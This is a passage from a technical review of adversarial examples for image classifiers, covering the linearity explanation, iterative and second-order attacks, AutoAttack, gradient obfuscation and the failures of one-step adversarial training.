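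The main evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" was the success of FGSM. But a successful one-step attack shows only that the gradient's direction remains useful over the whole step. The loss may still rise by much more or less than the linear approximation predicts. The paper also plotted a maxout network's raw scores as a handwritten 4 was moved along the FGSM direction. The scores followed straight segments joined by kinks. The wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, although the plot covered only one digit.

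Another test compared the maxout network's mistakes on perturbed digits with those of a shallow linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a radial basis function network, which is strongly non-linear, did so 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. The maxout network therefore seems to have learned something similar to the linear classifier.

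Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that linearity is not a sufficient explanation. They accept that many tiny changes add up in a weighted sum, but argue that the sum also grows with the number of pixels, so the relative change stays the same. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. To make the classifier get 99% of the digits wrong, they needed an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no more vulnerable.

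Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later found that enlarging photographs did make deep networks more vulnerable. The results are compatible because a regularised linear classifier averages over neighbouring pixels with similar values by spreading its weight across them, which the deep networks did not learn to do from ordinary training.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes of images for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise and weights the right half evenly. An attacker who follows the gradient to the decision boundary has to turn the whole right half grey, which a person would also consider halfway between the classes.

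They suggest instead that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary is tilted so that it lies close to the data. Suppose one class lies at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), with almost no variation in the second coordinate. The sign of x₁ separates the classes perfectly, and so does the sign of x₁ + 10x₂. But the distance from (1, 0) to the boundary is 1 for the first classifier and 0.10 for the second. Both classifiers are linear, so linearity can't explain why the second is ten times easier to fool.

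This objection concerns the cause of adversarial examples and does not establish how well a linear function approximates a deep network. The linear approximation is exact for both classifiers in the example.

### Counting the kinks

For ReLU networks, a computer can find every kink along a line between two images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* gives an algorithm that does this layer by layer. If a unit's input changes linearly from 2 to −3, for example, the unit switches off two fifths of the way along, and the algorithm splits the line there. It then processes each piece separately in the next layer. This often takes only seconds for a network with more than 60,000 units, because most units never switch along the line.

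According to the paper, the greater non-linearity along FGSM directions described earlier disproves the core assumption of the linear explanation. Networks trained with DiffAI, a method for provable robustness, were much less non-linear.

However, the number of kinks is a poor measure of the linearisation error, because the changes in gradient at many kinks can mostly cancel, as in the random network discussed earlier. The counts show that the tested networks aren't exactly linear around an image, but they may still be nearly linear.

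### Predicted and actual distances

Balda and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They linearised the class scores of four ordinarily trained networks and computed the average one-step estimate of the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary, J(0)/‖g‖₁. They also ran DeepFool, which repeats the linearisation. Neither method had a fixed budget, and both moved in adversarial directions.

| Network | Data | One-step estimate | DeepFool distance |
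|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | handwritten digits | 0.034 | 0.036 |
| LeNet-5 | handwritten digits | 0.061 | 0.077 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The estimate is nearly right for the small digit network. For both CIFAR-10 networks, it is only about a third of the actual distance to the boundary, so a perturbation of the predicted size would typically fall well short.

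The two columns aren't on quite the same scale. Balda and colleagues divide DeepFool's distance by the image's largest pixel value (its ℓ∞ norm), but they don't divide the one-step estimate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this makes little difference for digits, which usually contain nearly white pixels. It increases the distance for darker photographs, but the brightest value in a typical photograph would have to be about 0.33 to account for a threefold gap. Rounding also matters when the estimate is as small as 0.002, and DeepFool may miss the nearest boundary point, so the true gap could be somewhat smaller.

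### How the gradient changes on the way

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the gradient changes between an image and the edge of the budget. They used two adversarially trained networks, one for CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and one for ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. For each image they chose a perturbation v, either random or along the gradient, and divided it into 100 equal parts. At each point they computed the relative change

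$$\alpha_i=\frac{\|\nabla f(x+\tfrac{i}{100}v)-\nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|},$$

where f is the network's output before the loss.

In random directions, α stayed very small and varied little between images. In adversarial directions, the change from one point to the next was still very small, but the total change was larger and varied a lot. The small changes between neighbouring points are weak evidence of linearity. A hundred changes, each 1% of the original gradient, would add up to 100% of it if they all pointed the same way, or to about 10% if their directions were random.

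The total change α bounds the linearisation error. For an ℓ2 step along the gradient, if α rises steadily to 0.4, the Taylor remainder is at most 20% of the predicted change. The actual error may be much smaller, because gradient changes perpendicular to the step don't affect the output along it.

ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many values as CIFAR-100 images, but the average α was nearly the same for both. Melamed and colleagues take this as a sign that near-linearity also holds in adversarial directions. The comparison is at most suggestive, because the two networks also differ in architecture and budget, and two image sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

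Melamed and colleagues also plotted the true scores against the linearised ones along the path from an image to its adversarial example. The true curves stayed close to the linear prediction, though they weren't straight. The scores looked less linear for an image on which a standard set of attacks had failed. They conjecture that adversarial examples are harder to find where the network is less linear. If so, plots of successful attacks tend to show the network where it is most linear.

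Their paper also extends the theory of random networks to some trained ones. If the training images all lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, training a two-layer network changes its first-layer weights only within that subspace. The weight components at right angles to the subspace keep their random starting values. Melamed and colleagues prove that, for suitable smooth activations, the gradient at right angles to the subspace changes little relative to its size, provided the perturbation is small relative to the square root of the number of dimensions outside the subspace. This result is consistent with the view that the decision boundary is tilted towards the data.

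The theorem describes large networks and inputs better than ordinary ones. With 3,000 outside dimensions, 1,000 hidden units and an activation whose slope changes at a rate of at most 1, a step of length 1 changes the gradient by at most 1.3, with 99% confidence. For an activation such as a smoothed leaky ReLU, the gradient's guaranteed minimum length is less than 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee in this case. Real photographs also don't lie exactly in a flat subspace.

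### Using the linear model to choose a target

Melamed and colleagues use near-linearity in an attack called MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting). "Mesoscopic" refers to the typical distance to an adversarial example, which is long enough for many ReLU units to switch on or off but short compared with the distance over which the network is highly non-linear.

The MALT paper compares its attack with AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for measuring robust accuracy. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes. MALT takes the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes and ranks them by DeepFool's ratio of score gap to slope. It computes this ratio once, at the original image, whereas DeepFool recomputes it at every step. MALT then attacks the nine classes with the smallest ratios in turn, using APGD, a form of PGD that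 adapts its step size.

On nine adversarially trained networks, MALT fooled every image that AutoAttack did, and usually a few more.

| Data and budget | Networks | Robust accuracy, MALT minus AutoAttack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 4 | 0 to −0.07 points | 3.4 to 3.9 times |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 5 | −0.02 to −0.06 points | 4.9 to 5.2 times |

The gain in success is only one to three of the 5,000 ImageNet images per network. In two examples, the class that worked ranked only 18th or 52nd by score, so AutoAttack had never targeted it. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of 100 didn't improve the result on the network where Melamed and colleagues tried it.

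MALT is faster because it leaves out AutoAttack's other attacks. AutoAttack needs up to 9,727 forward and backward runs of the network per image, including 5,000 for a black-box attack that doesn't use gradients. MALT needs at most 1,900, including 100 for the ranking. Better targets make the omitted attacks unnecessary on these networks, but the black-box attack may still be needed for a network whose gradients are misleading.

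A linear model can rank target classes well even if its distance estimates are wrong. If every true distance were three times the estimate, the ranking would be exactly right. If the true distances were instead between 2.5 and 3.5 times the estimates, only classes whose estimates differ by less than a factor of 1.4 could be ranked in the wrong order. For example, a class with an estimate of 0.010 would be at most 0.035 away, while one with an estimate of 0.015 would be at least 0.0375 away.

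The errors for different classes are probably related, because the original class's score appears in every gap. If that score falls more slowly than predicted, every other class becomes harder to reach. MALT also has nine attempts, so it doesn't have to rank the easiest class first. Once MALT has chosen a target, APGD computes new gradients as it moves and never uses the estimated distance.

### Ordinary and robust networks on ImageNet

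Melamed and colleagues tested only adversarially trained networks, and adversarial training can make a network much more linear. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compares three versions of a Swin Transformer, a transformer-based image classifier. One was trained normally, one was trained adversarially, and one was trained on clean images with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, ‖g‖₁.

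To measure how linear the loss is along random directions, they picked two random perturbations within 4/255 and a random point on the line between them. They then took the squared difference between the loss at that point and the value linearly interpolated from the losses at the two ends. They also computed the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian at the clean image, a measure of curvature, and divided it by the gradient's ℓ2 norm.

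| Training | Mean squared linearity error | Mean gradient length | Mean curvature ÷ gradient length | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00355 | 28.7 | about 10,000 | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.0000186 | 0.31 | 2.15 | 52% |
| Adversarial | 0.0000082 | 0.31 | 2.17 | 56% |

The typical error (the square root of the squared error) is 0.060 for the ordinary network, 0.004 with the gradient penalty and 0.003 with adversarial training. This is a reduction of 14 to 21 times in the robust networks. Squaring exaggerates the difference, so their squared error is lower by about two orders of magnitude.

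Some of that reduction reflects a flatter loss. The robust networks' gradients are about 90 times shorter, and dividing a function by 90 makes its linearisation error 90 times smaller without making it any more linear. Relative to the average gradient, the ordinary network has the smaller error in random directions. This comparison is rough, because the values vary enormously between images and a few extreme ones may dominate the averages.

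The curvature figures do account for the gradient's size, and they show a much larger difference between the networks, of more than three orders of magnitude. They measure curvature in the most curved direction, which random perturbations mostly miss. If the curvature stays constant along the step, the Taylor remainder bound guarantees that the error in that direction stays below 10% of the predicted change for a step of length 0.09 in the adversarially trained network, but only for a step of 0.00002 in the ordinary one. A perturbation that changes every value by 4/255 has a length of about 6 on the pixel scale, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at the full budget, even for the adversarially trained network.

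Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tracked the loss and gradient as they moved 1,000 images toward adversarial examples computed with a five-step PGD attack. The ordinary network's average loss quickly rose above 6.9, the loss from guessing at random among 1,000 classes. In both robust networks, the loss and the gradient grew considerably, so an approximation based on the gradient at the original image would underestimate the increase in loss.

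The two robust networks have almost the same gradient length and curvature at the clean image. A short distance away, the curvature of the network trained with the gradient penalty rises sharply relative to the adversarially trained one, and its loss is also higher. Measurements at the clean image can therefore miss errors that appear well within the perturbation budget.

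## How much do repeated or second-order steps recover?

Because the gradient changes between the original image and the edge of the budget, a multi-step attack takes a short step with the closed-form solution, computes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. The linear approximation then only has to hold over each short step.

### Four ways to repeat the step

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin et al., 2016) introduced the *basic iterative method*, which repeats FGSM in steps of 1/255 and clips every pixel to within ε of its original value after each step. For ε = 8/255, the method takes 10 steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the limit.

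*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) adds a random starting point and works for any ℓp norm. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general form:

1. Choose a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g of J at x + δ.
3. Add the closed-form perturbation for g, with a step size α in place of ε. Under ℓ∞ this is −α sign(g), and under ℓ2 it is −αg/‖g‖₂.
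4. If the total exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that doesn't.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that the basic iterative method is essentially the same algorithm as PGD, and the library makes PGD's random start optional. Balda and colleagues avoid the projection by taking T steps of size ε/T, which can't add up to more than ε, but a step in the wrong direction still uses up ε/T of the budget.

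The *Frank–Wolfe* variant also needs no projection. At each new gradient, the attacker computes the closed-form solution s for the full budget ε and moves a fraction η of the way towards it:

$$\delta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\delta + \eta\,s.$$

A weighted average of two allowed perturbations is also allowed, so the attack stays within the budget. Setting η = 1 replaces the old perturbation with s.

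DeepFool has no fixed budget and repeats its closed-form step from each new point until the label changes. It recomputes the nearest rival class at each step, so its target can change.

### Step size and starting point

In the curved example, J(δ) = 0.5 + gᵀδ + 2‖δ‖² with g = (3, −1, 0.5), one ℓ2 step stops short of the boundary. Linearising again removes nearly all of the error:

| DeepFool step | Distance from the original | Margin left |
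|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1562 | 0.0488 |
| 2 | 0.1751 | 0.0007 |
| 3 | 0.1754 | 0.0000002 |

The true distance is 0.1754. Because this margin curves upwards, every step falls slightly short, and in exact arithmetic the attack would never cross the boundary. DeepFool therefore lengthens its perturbation by 2%. Lengthening the two-step perturbation by this amount gives 0.1786, which crosses the boundary.

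With a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the margin that repeated sign steps reach depends on the step size. FGSM reaches a margin of −0.160, and the optimum is −0.171, with the third coordinate at −0.125. Four sign steps of 0.05 reach −0.170. The third coordinate then alternates between −0.10 and −0.15 because every sign step has the same length. With steps of 0.2, it would jump between −0.2 and 0, and the margin would never improve on FGSM's. Steps of 0.025 happen to land exactly on the optimum, but they need twice as many gradients as steps of 0.05.

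Small steps can also stop at a local minimum far from the best point. The earlier one-coordinate objective, J(δ) = 0.01δ − δ³ with a budget of 1, is an example. FGSM moves to δ = −1, where J is 0.99. Small steps from zero stop at a local minimum at δ = −0.058, where J is −0.0004. The lowest value within the budget is −0.99, at δ = 1. An attacker who takes small steps from a random point between −1 and 1 reaches that minimum if the starting point is above 0.058, which happens 47% of the time. With five independent starts, at least one reaches it 96% of the time.

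A random start helps the attacker escape a poor local optimum or a flat spot at the original image, but each restart requires another full run. Croce and Hein's FAB attack restarts from perturbations half the size of the best one found so far. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) instead varies the step size at random within a single run, and reports better results than ordinary PGD on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with no extra computation.

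### What the extra steps gain on trained networks

In Balda and colleagues' 2018 experiments, iterative attacks fooled classifiers more often than one-step attacks, but the gap was small on one digit network and one CIFAR-10 network. Repeating the step mattered much more on the colourisation network, where it accounted for the loss of more than 10 decibels described earlier. Later steps probably helped as extra rounds of power iteration do, by turning the perturbation from its largely random first direction towards the one the network amplifies most.

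*Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a one-step attack, a 20-step attack and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 network at 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and SOAR adds a training penalty derived from the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss.

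| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.5 | 30.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| PGD | 80.6 | 51.0 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| TRADES | 85.6 | 53.1 | 45.4 | 41.3 |
| SOAR | 88.0 | 55.7 | 56.1 | 19.7 |

On the ordinary network, FGSM fails on about 30% of the images, and repeated steps succeed on almost all of those. On the networks trained with PGD and TRADES, taking 20 steps instead of one gains only about 8 percentage points. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training makes a network more linear, which leaves less linearisation error for the extra steps to correct.

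The paper's results for handwritten digits look less reliable. It reports that one FGSM step at 8/255 leaves an ordinarily trained network with 0.07% accuracy, but Balda and colleagues needed budgets two to five times as large to fool 99% of digits with DeepFool, a multi-step attack.

### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can prove that a network is vulnerable on an image by finding a perturbation that changes the label, but if it finds none, another attack still might. For example, the SOAR network keeps 56.1% accuracy under PGD, which would make it the most robust network in the table, but AutoAttack finds perturbations within the same budget for another 36% of the test images.

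FGSM also does slightly better than PGD on that network. Twenty small steps should beat one large one, so this suggests that the gradient leads the attack astray. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three ways in which a defence can make gradients useless:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong. A defence that rounds pixel values to a few levels, for example, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.
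- *Stochastic gradients* change from run to run because the defence makes random choices, such as resizing the image by a random amount.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* become too small or too large to use, typically in very deep computations.

They examined nine uncertified defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on one of these effects, and attacks designed to get around that effect succeeded. For a shattered gradient, the attacker can run the real defence forwards and use a smooth substitute when computing derivatives. For a randomised defence, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

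Researchers often check for a few warning signs:

- One-step attacks beat multi-step ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Random search succeeds where gradients fail.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Any of these is good reason to suspect gradient obfuscation, but their absence doesn't rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checklist misses some cases, although researchers had begun to use it as a conclusive test.

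### AutoAttack

PGD can fail because of its settings, even without a deliberate obstacle. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When they ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained networks, the loss levelled off after a few steps except at extremely small step sizes, which didn't give better results. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

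Their replacement, APGD, starts with a step size of 2ε to explore the whole budget. It checks progress after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps of a 100-step run, and more often after that. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size didn't change there. After halving, the attack returns to the best point so far.

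They also introduce a new objective, the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR). It divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest raw scores:

$$J=\frac{z_c-\max_{l\ne c}z_l}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both gaps by ten and leaves J unchanged, so a defence can't weaken the attack just by inflating its scores. Inflated scores can weaken an attack that uses cross-entropy, because of the rounding problem described earlier. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, PGD with cross-entropy barely worked until Croce and Hein divided all the scores by a constant, which can't change any predicted label.

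Croce and Hein compared the methods on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, giving each attack the same number of steps. The table shows average robust accuracy in per cent. The PGD figures are for the version that most often did best.

| Objective | PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
| Margin | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 |

On average, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss gains more than four points, while adaptive steps gain one or two. But on individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

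AutoAttack combines four attacks, so that one can succeed where another fails. The white-box attacks each use 100 steps per run:

| Attack | Runs | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 1 | 200 |
| APGD on a targeted version of DLR | 9 target classes | 1,800 |
| FAB | 9 target classes | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 |

FAB takes more computation per step than APGD because it needs two forward passes as well as a backward one. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so a misleading gradient can't affect it. Matyasko and Chau (2021) argue in *PDPGD* that gradient-free attacks should be less precise than white-box attacks, so if they do better, the defence is probably hiding its gradients.

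Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and on 13 networks the drop was more than 10 points. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and a network that passes may still fail against an attack designed specifically for it.

Against adversarially trained networks, stronger attacks may find few additional adversarial examples. Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, list the robust accuracy originally claimed for networks beside the best later evaluations. At 8/255, one well-known CIFAR-10 network fell from 44.7% to 44.0%, and another from 62.5% to 59.5%. MALT, which chooses target classes better, lowered AutoAttack's figures by at most 0.07 points.

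### Comparing attacks at equal cost

PGD tests one perturbation budget per run, so a researcher who wants robust accuracy at ten budgets has to run it ten times. A minimum-norm attack finds the smallest successful perturbation for each image, so one run covers every budget.

Pintor and colleagues' FMN attack combines both forms of the problem. Until it first changes the label, it sets its budget to the current perturbation's size plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance, J/‖g‖q. It then takes a projected gradient step within that budget. After its first success, it shrinks the budget by a small percentage whenever the predicted label is wrong and enlarges it whenever the label is right. These adjustments get smaller over time, so the perturbation settles near the boundary. An error in the linear estimate does little harm because the next step corrects it. Pintor and colleagues report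 that FMN finds smaller perturbations faster than earlier ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks and roughly matches the best ℓ2 ones.

Claims about how much repeated or second-order steps recover are hard to compare because papers use different networks and measure computation differently. One "step" may take two passes through the network or several hundred. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts every forward and backward pass and stops each attack at a common limit. It also records the best perturbation each attack found, since many implementations return the last one.

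Their score covers all budgets at once. They plot robust accuracy against ε and measure the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. An attack's score is the area it removes divided by the area the best combination of all tested attacks removes. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and the combination brings accuracy to zero at ε = 0.1. An attack that never succeeds would leave an area of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the combination leaves 0.03, it removes 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06. An attack that leaves 0.045 removes 0.09 − 0.045 = 0.045, so it scores 0.045/0.06 = 0.75. A score of 1 means no tested attack did better on any image, but all of them may have missed a smaller perturbation.

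Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that only a few consistently beat the rest. Implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results, and the researchers found five programming errors in the code of some attacks. A surprising robustness figure may therefore reflect the attack's code rather than the network.

### Keeping the quadratic term

Instead of recomputing the gradient, an attacker can use a better approximation. With H for the Hessian of J at the original image, the problem becomes

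$$\min_{\delta}\; J(0)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon,$$

and the solution usually has the form

$$\delta=-(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g.$$

If the quadratic's minimum lies within the budget, λ is zero. Otherwise the attacker raises λ until δ has length ε. When λ is large compared with H, δ points approximately along −g, the ordinary ℓ2 direction. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the quadratic problem is NP-hard in general.

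In the curved example, the quadratic is exact and gives the distance of 0.1754 at once. But DeepFool reaches 0.1751 with two gradients, so the Hessian adds very little. The Hessian would help more if the margin curved differently in different directions, because the best direction would no longer be −g.

In *TEAM*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) solve the quadratic problem and increase the budget in small steps until the label changes. On CIFAR-10, their attack always succeeded, with a mean ℓ2 size of 0.29. They report a mean size of 1.63 and an 86% success rate for PGD, and 0.16 and 81% for DeepFool. Neither comparison is fair. PGD was run with a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and nothing to keep the ℓ2 size small. The DeepFool implementation leaves out a division by the gradient's length, the same error as in Balda and colleagues' printed formula, so its steps had the wrong size.

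Computing the Hessian also takes a lot of computation. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has over nine million entries, and computing it one column at a time takes about 3,000 extra gradients. The TEAM paper acknowledges this problem and proposes a faster variant that replaces the Hessian with ggᵀ, which contains no information beyond the gradient. To invert ggᵀ, the attacker has to add a small multiple μ of the identity matrix. The step then becomes −Jg/(‖g‖₂² + μ), which is almost exactly DeepFool's step.

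Qian's 2024 attack, SOAE, avoids storing the Hessian. It approximates H⁻¹g by a combination of g, Hg, H²g and so on, which span a *Krylov subspace*, and computes each product with H from the difference between two gradients. On the PGD-trained ResNet-18, SOAE lowered accuracy to 38.2%, compared with 40.6% for AutoAttack. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, SOAE lowered it to 40.3% and AutoAttack to 48.7%. AutoAttack was much stronger on the SOAR network, where it lowered accuracy to 19.7%, compared with 35.5% for SOAE.

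Qian and colleagues stress that SOAE needs fewer than four iterations, while PGD needs 7 to 20. But at their recommended settings, each SOAE iteration on a CIFAR-10 image uses a subspace of 65 to 117 dimensions, and each dimension requires about one gradient. Four iterations take roughly 260 to 470 gradients, at least 13 times as many as 20-step PGD. On ImageNet images, a single iteration takes 746 to 1,324 gradients. SOAE took an hour longer than AutoAttack to attack all of CIFAR-10.

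The paper's derivation doesn't explain the reported gains either. Setting the derivative of the quadratic loss to zero gives −H⁻¹g, where g and H are now the gradient and Hessian of the loss, but the paper prints H⁻¹g. If the loss curves upwards, the step with the minus sign leads to the quadratic's lowest point, whereas the attacker wants to raise the loss. The printed step does then raise it, but favours the directions in which the loss curves least, while the best step within an ℓ2 budget favours those in which it curves most. A gain of 2 to 8 points over AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks would also be far larger than MALT's. The result needs an independent test that gives PGD the same number of gradients and checks that every final image is within 8/255.

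### Why the Hessian says little about a ReLU network

A ReLU network's raw scores are exactly linear between kinks, so their Hessian is zero there, and at a kink the Hessian doesn't exist. A second-order attack on the margin between raw scores is therefore the same as a linear one.

The cross-entropy loss does have a Hessian, but all of its curvature comes from softmax. With A for the Jacobian of the raw scores and p for the probabilities, it is

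$$H=A^{\top}\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)A.$$

This contains only first derivatives of the network and does not show where the next unit will switch. With ten classes, it describes curvature along at most nine of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions, so a Krylov method would finish within nine steps in exact arithmetic. SOAE's 65 to 117 dimensions suggest that its gradient differences also reflect rounding errors or units that switch between the two points.

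A second gradient, computed after the first step, reflects the units that have switched. In the earlier ReLU example, one unit switches on once the first coordinate has fallen by 0.1. Linear and quadratic attacks on the margin both predict a distance of 0.156 and stop short of the boundary. DeepFool computes a new gradient at that point, where the slope has changed, and reaches the boundary in its second step, at a distance of 0.213. That is 6% more than the true minimum of 0.200, because the direction of the first step was no longer the best once the unit had switched on. Projecting the original point onto the newly linearised boundary, which FAB does as part of each step, gives the minimum exactly.

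## What goes wrong when a network is trained against the one-step attack?

Adversarial training attacks a network throughout its training and fits the weights to the perturbed images. With θ for the weights and L for the training loss, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where the average runs over images x with labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training uses the best perturbation that some attack finds.

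The amount of computation that adversarial training takes depends mostly on the attack. An N-step attack adds N forward and backward passes to the one that updates the weights. Training against seven-step PGD therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, while training against one-step FGSM takes twice as much.

### A penalty on the gradient

If the linear approximation replaces the loss in the inner problem, the closed-form solution gives the largest possible rise, ε‖∇ₓL‖q. The whole problem becomes

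$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta;\,x,\,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(\theta;\,x,\,y)\|_q\big].$$

This is ordinary training with a penalty on the input gradient, measured in the dual norm. Training with the penalty directly can work fairly well. The Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained this way came within 4 points of the adversarially trained one under AutoAttack.

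FGSM training differs in one detail. It uses the linear approximation to choose δ, but then computes the real loss at x + δ. With r for the linearisation error at that point,

$$L(x+\delta)=L(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL\|_1+r.$$

Training can lower this sum as intended, by fitting the clean image or flattening the loss. It can also lower the sum by making r strongly negative, but then the linear approximation is wrong and the network is no safer.

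Suppose the loss is 0.1 + 4t(1 − t) after a fraction t of the FGSM perturbation. Extrapolating the slope at the image gives a loss of 4.1 at the full step. The real loss there is 0.1, the same as on the clean image, so r = −4 cancels the penalty and training has nothing to correct. Halfway along, however, the loss is 1.1, so the correct class has a probability of only 0.33, and an attacker who takes smaller steps will find that point.

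### How the loophole came to light

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found this failure in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin's group had trained on ImageNet. The group trained it against a one-step variant of FGSM that moves an image towards the class with the lowest score, with a budget of up to 16/256. The network resisted one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. The table compares this network with an ordinary Inception v3.

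| Measure | Ordinary network | Trained against one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one step, as a share of an iterative attack's | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Mean gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Errors under the one-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Errors under two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Errors under a random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

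(The paper describes the first figure as getting "within 19%" of the optimum, but the fall to 7% is a deterioration only if the figures are shares.)

The gradient grew by 70% with training, and the linear approximation to the loss became less accurate. Training therefore did not work as a gradient penalty, which should have shrunk the gradient.

The attack in the last row changes every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, computes the gradient at the resulting image, and uses the other half for the closed-form step. It needs only one gradient, yet it beat the two-step attack on the trained network, because near the original image the gradient was a less effective direction for an attack than a random one.

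Perturbations computed on a different network, Inception v4, also caused more errors (36.3%) than the one-step attack computed on the trained network. Perturbations computed on the trained network did less damage to other networks than perturbations computed on an ordinary network. So training had weakened the attack as well as fitting the network to it. Tramèr and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, where a system scores well on a formal objective in a way its designers didn't intend.

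One remedy is to take some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training can't distort. For Inception v3, this lowered the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. But white-box attacks with several steps or a random first step still succeeded about as often as before.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training became popular again after Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made two small changes to it in *Fast is better than free*. They started each attack at a uniformly random point within the budget, and they lengthened the step to 1.25ε before clipping the total perturbation to ε. In their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy against 50-step PGD with ten restarts depended heavily on these settings.

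| Training attack | Clean accuracy, % | Robust accuracy, % | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1 | 38.9 | 7.9 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |

The rows with zeros show a failure that Wong and colleagues named *catastrophic overfitting*. At some point in training, robust accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. The drop cannot be predicted from clean accuracy. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the collapse often happens within a single epoch (one pass through the training data) and that accuracy under FGSM rises as it happens, sometimes above clean accuracy.

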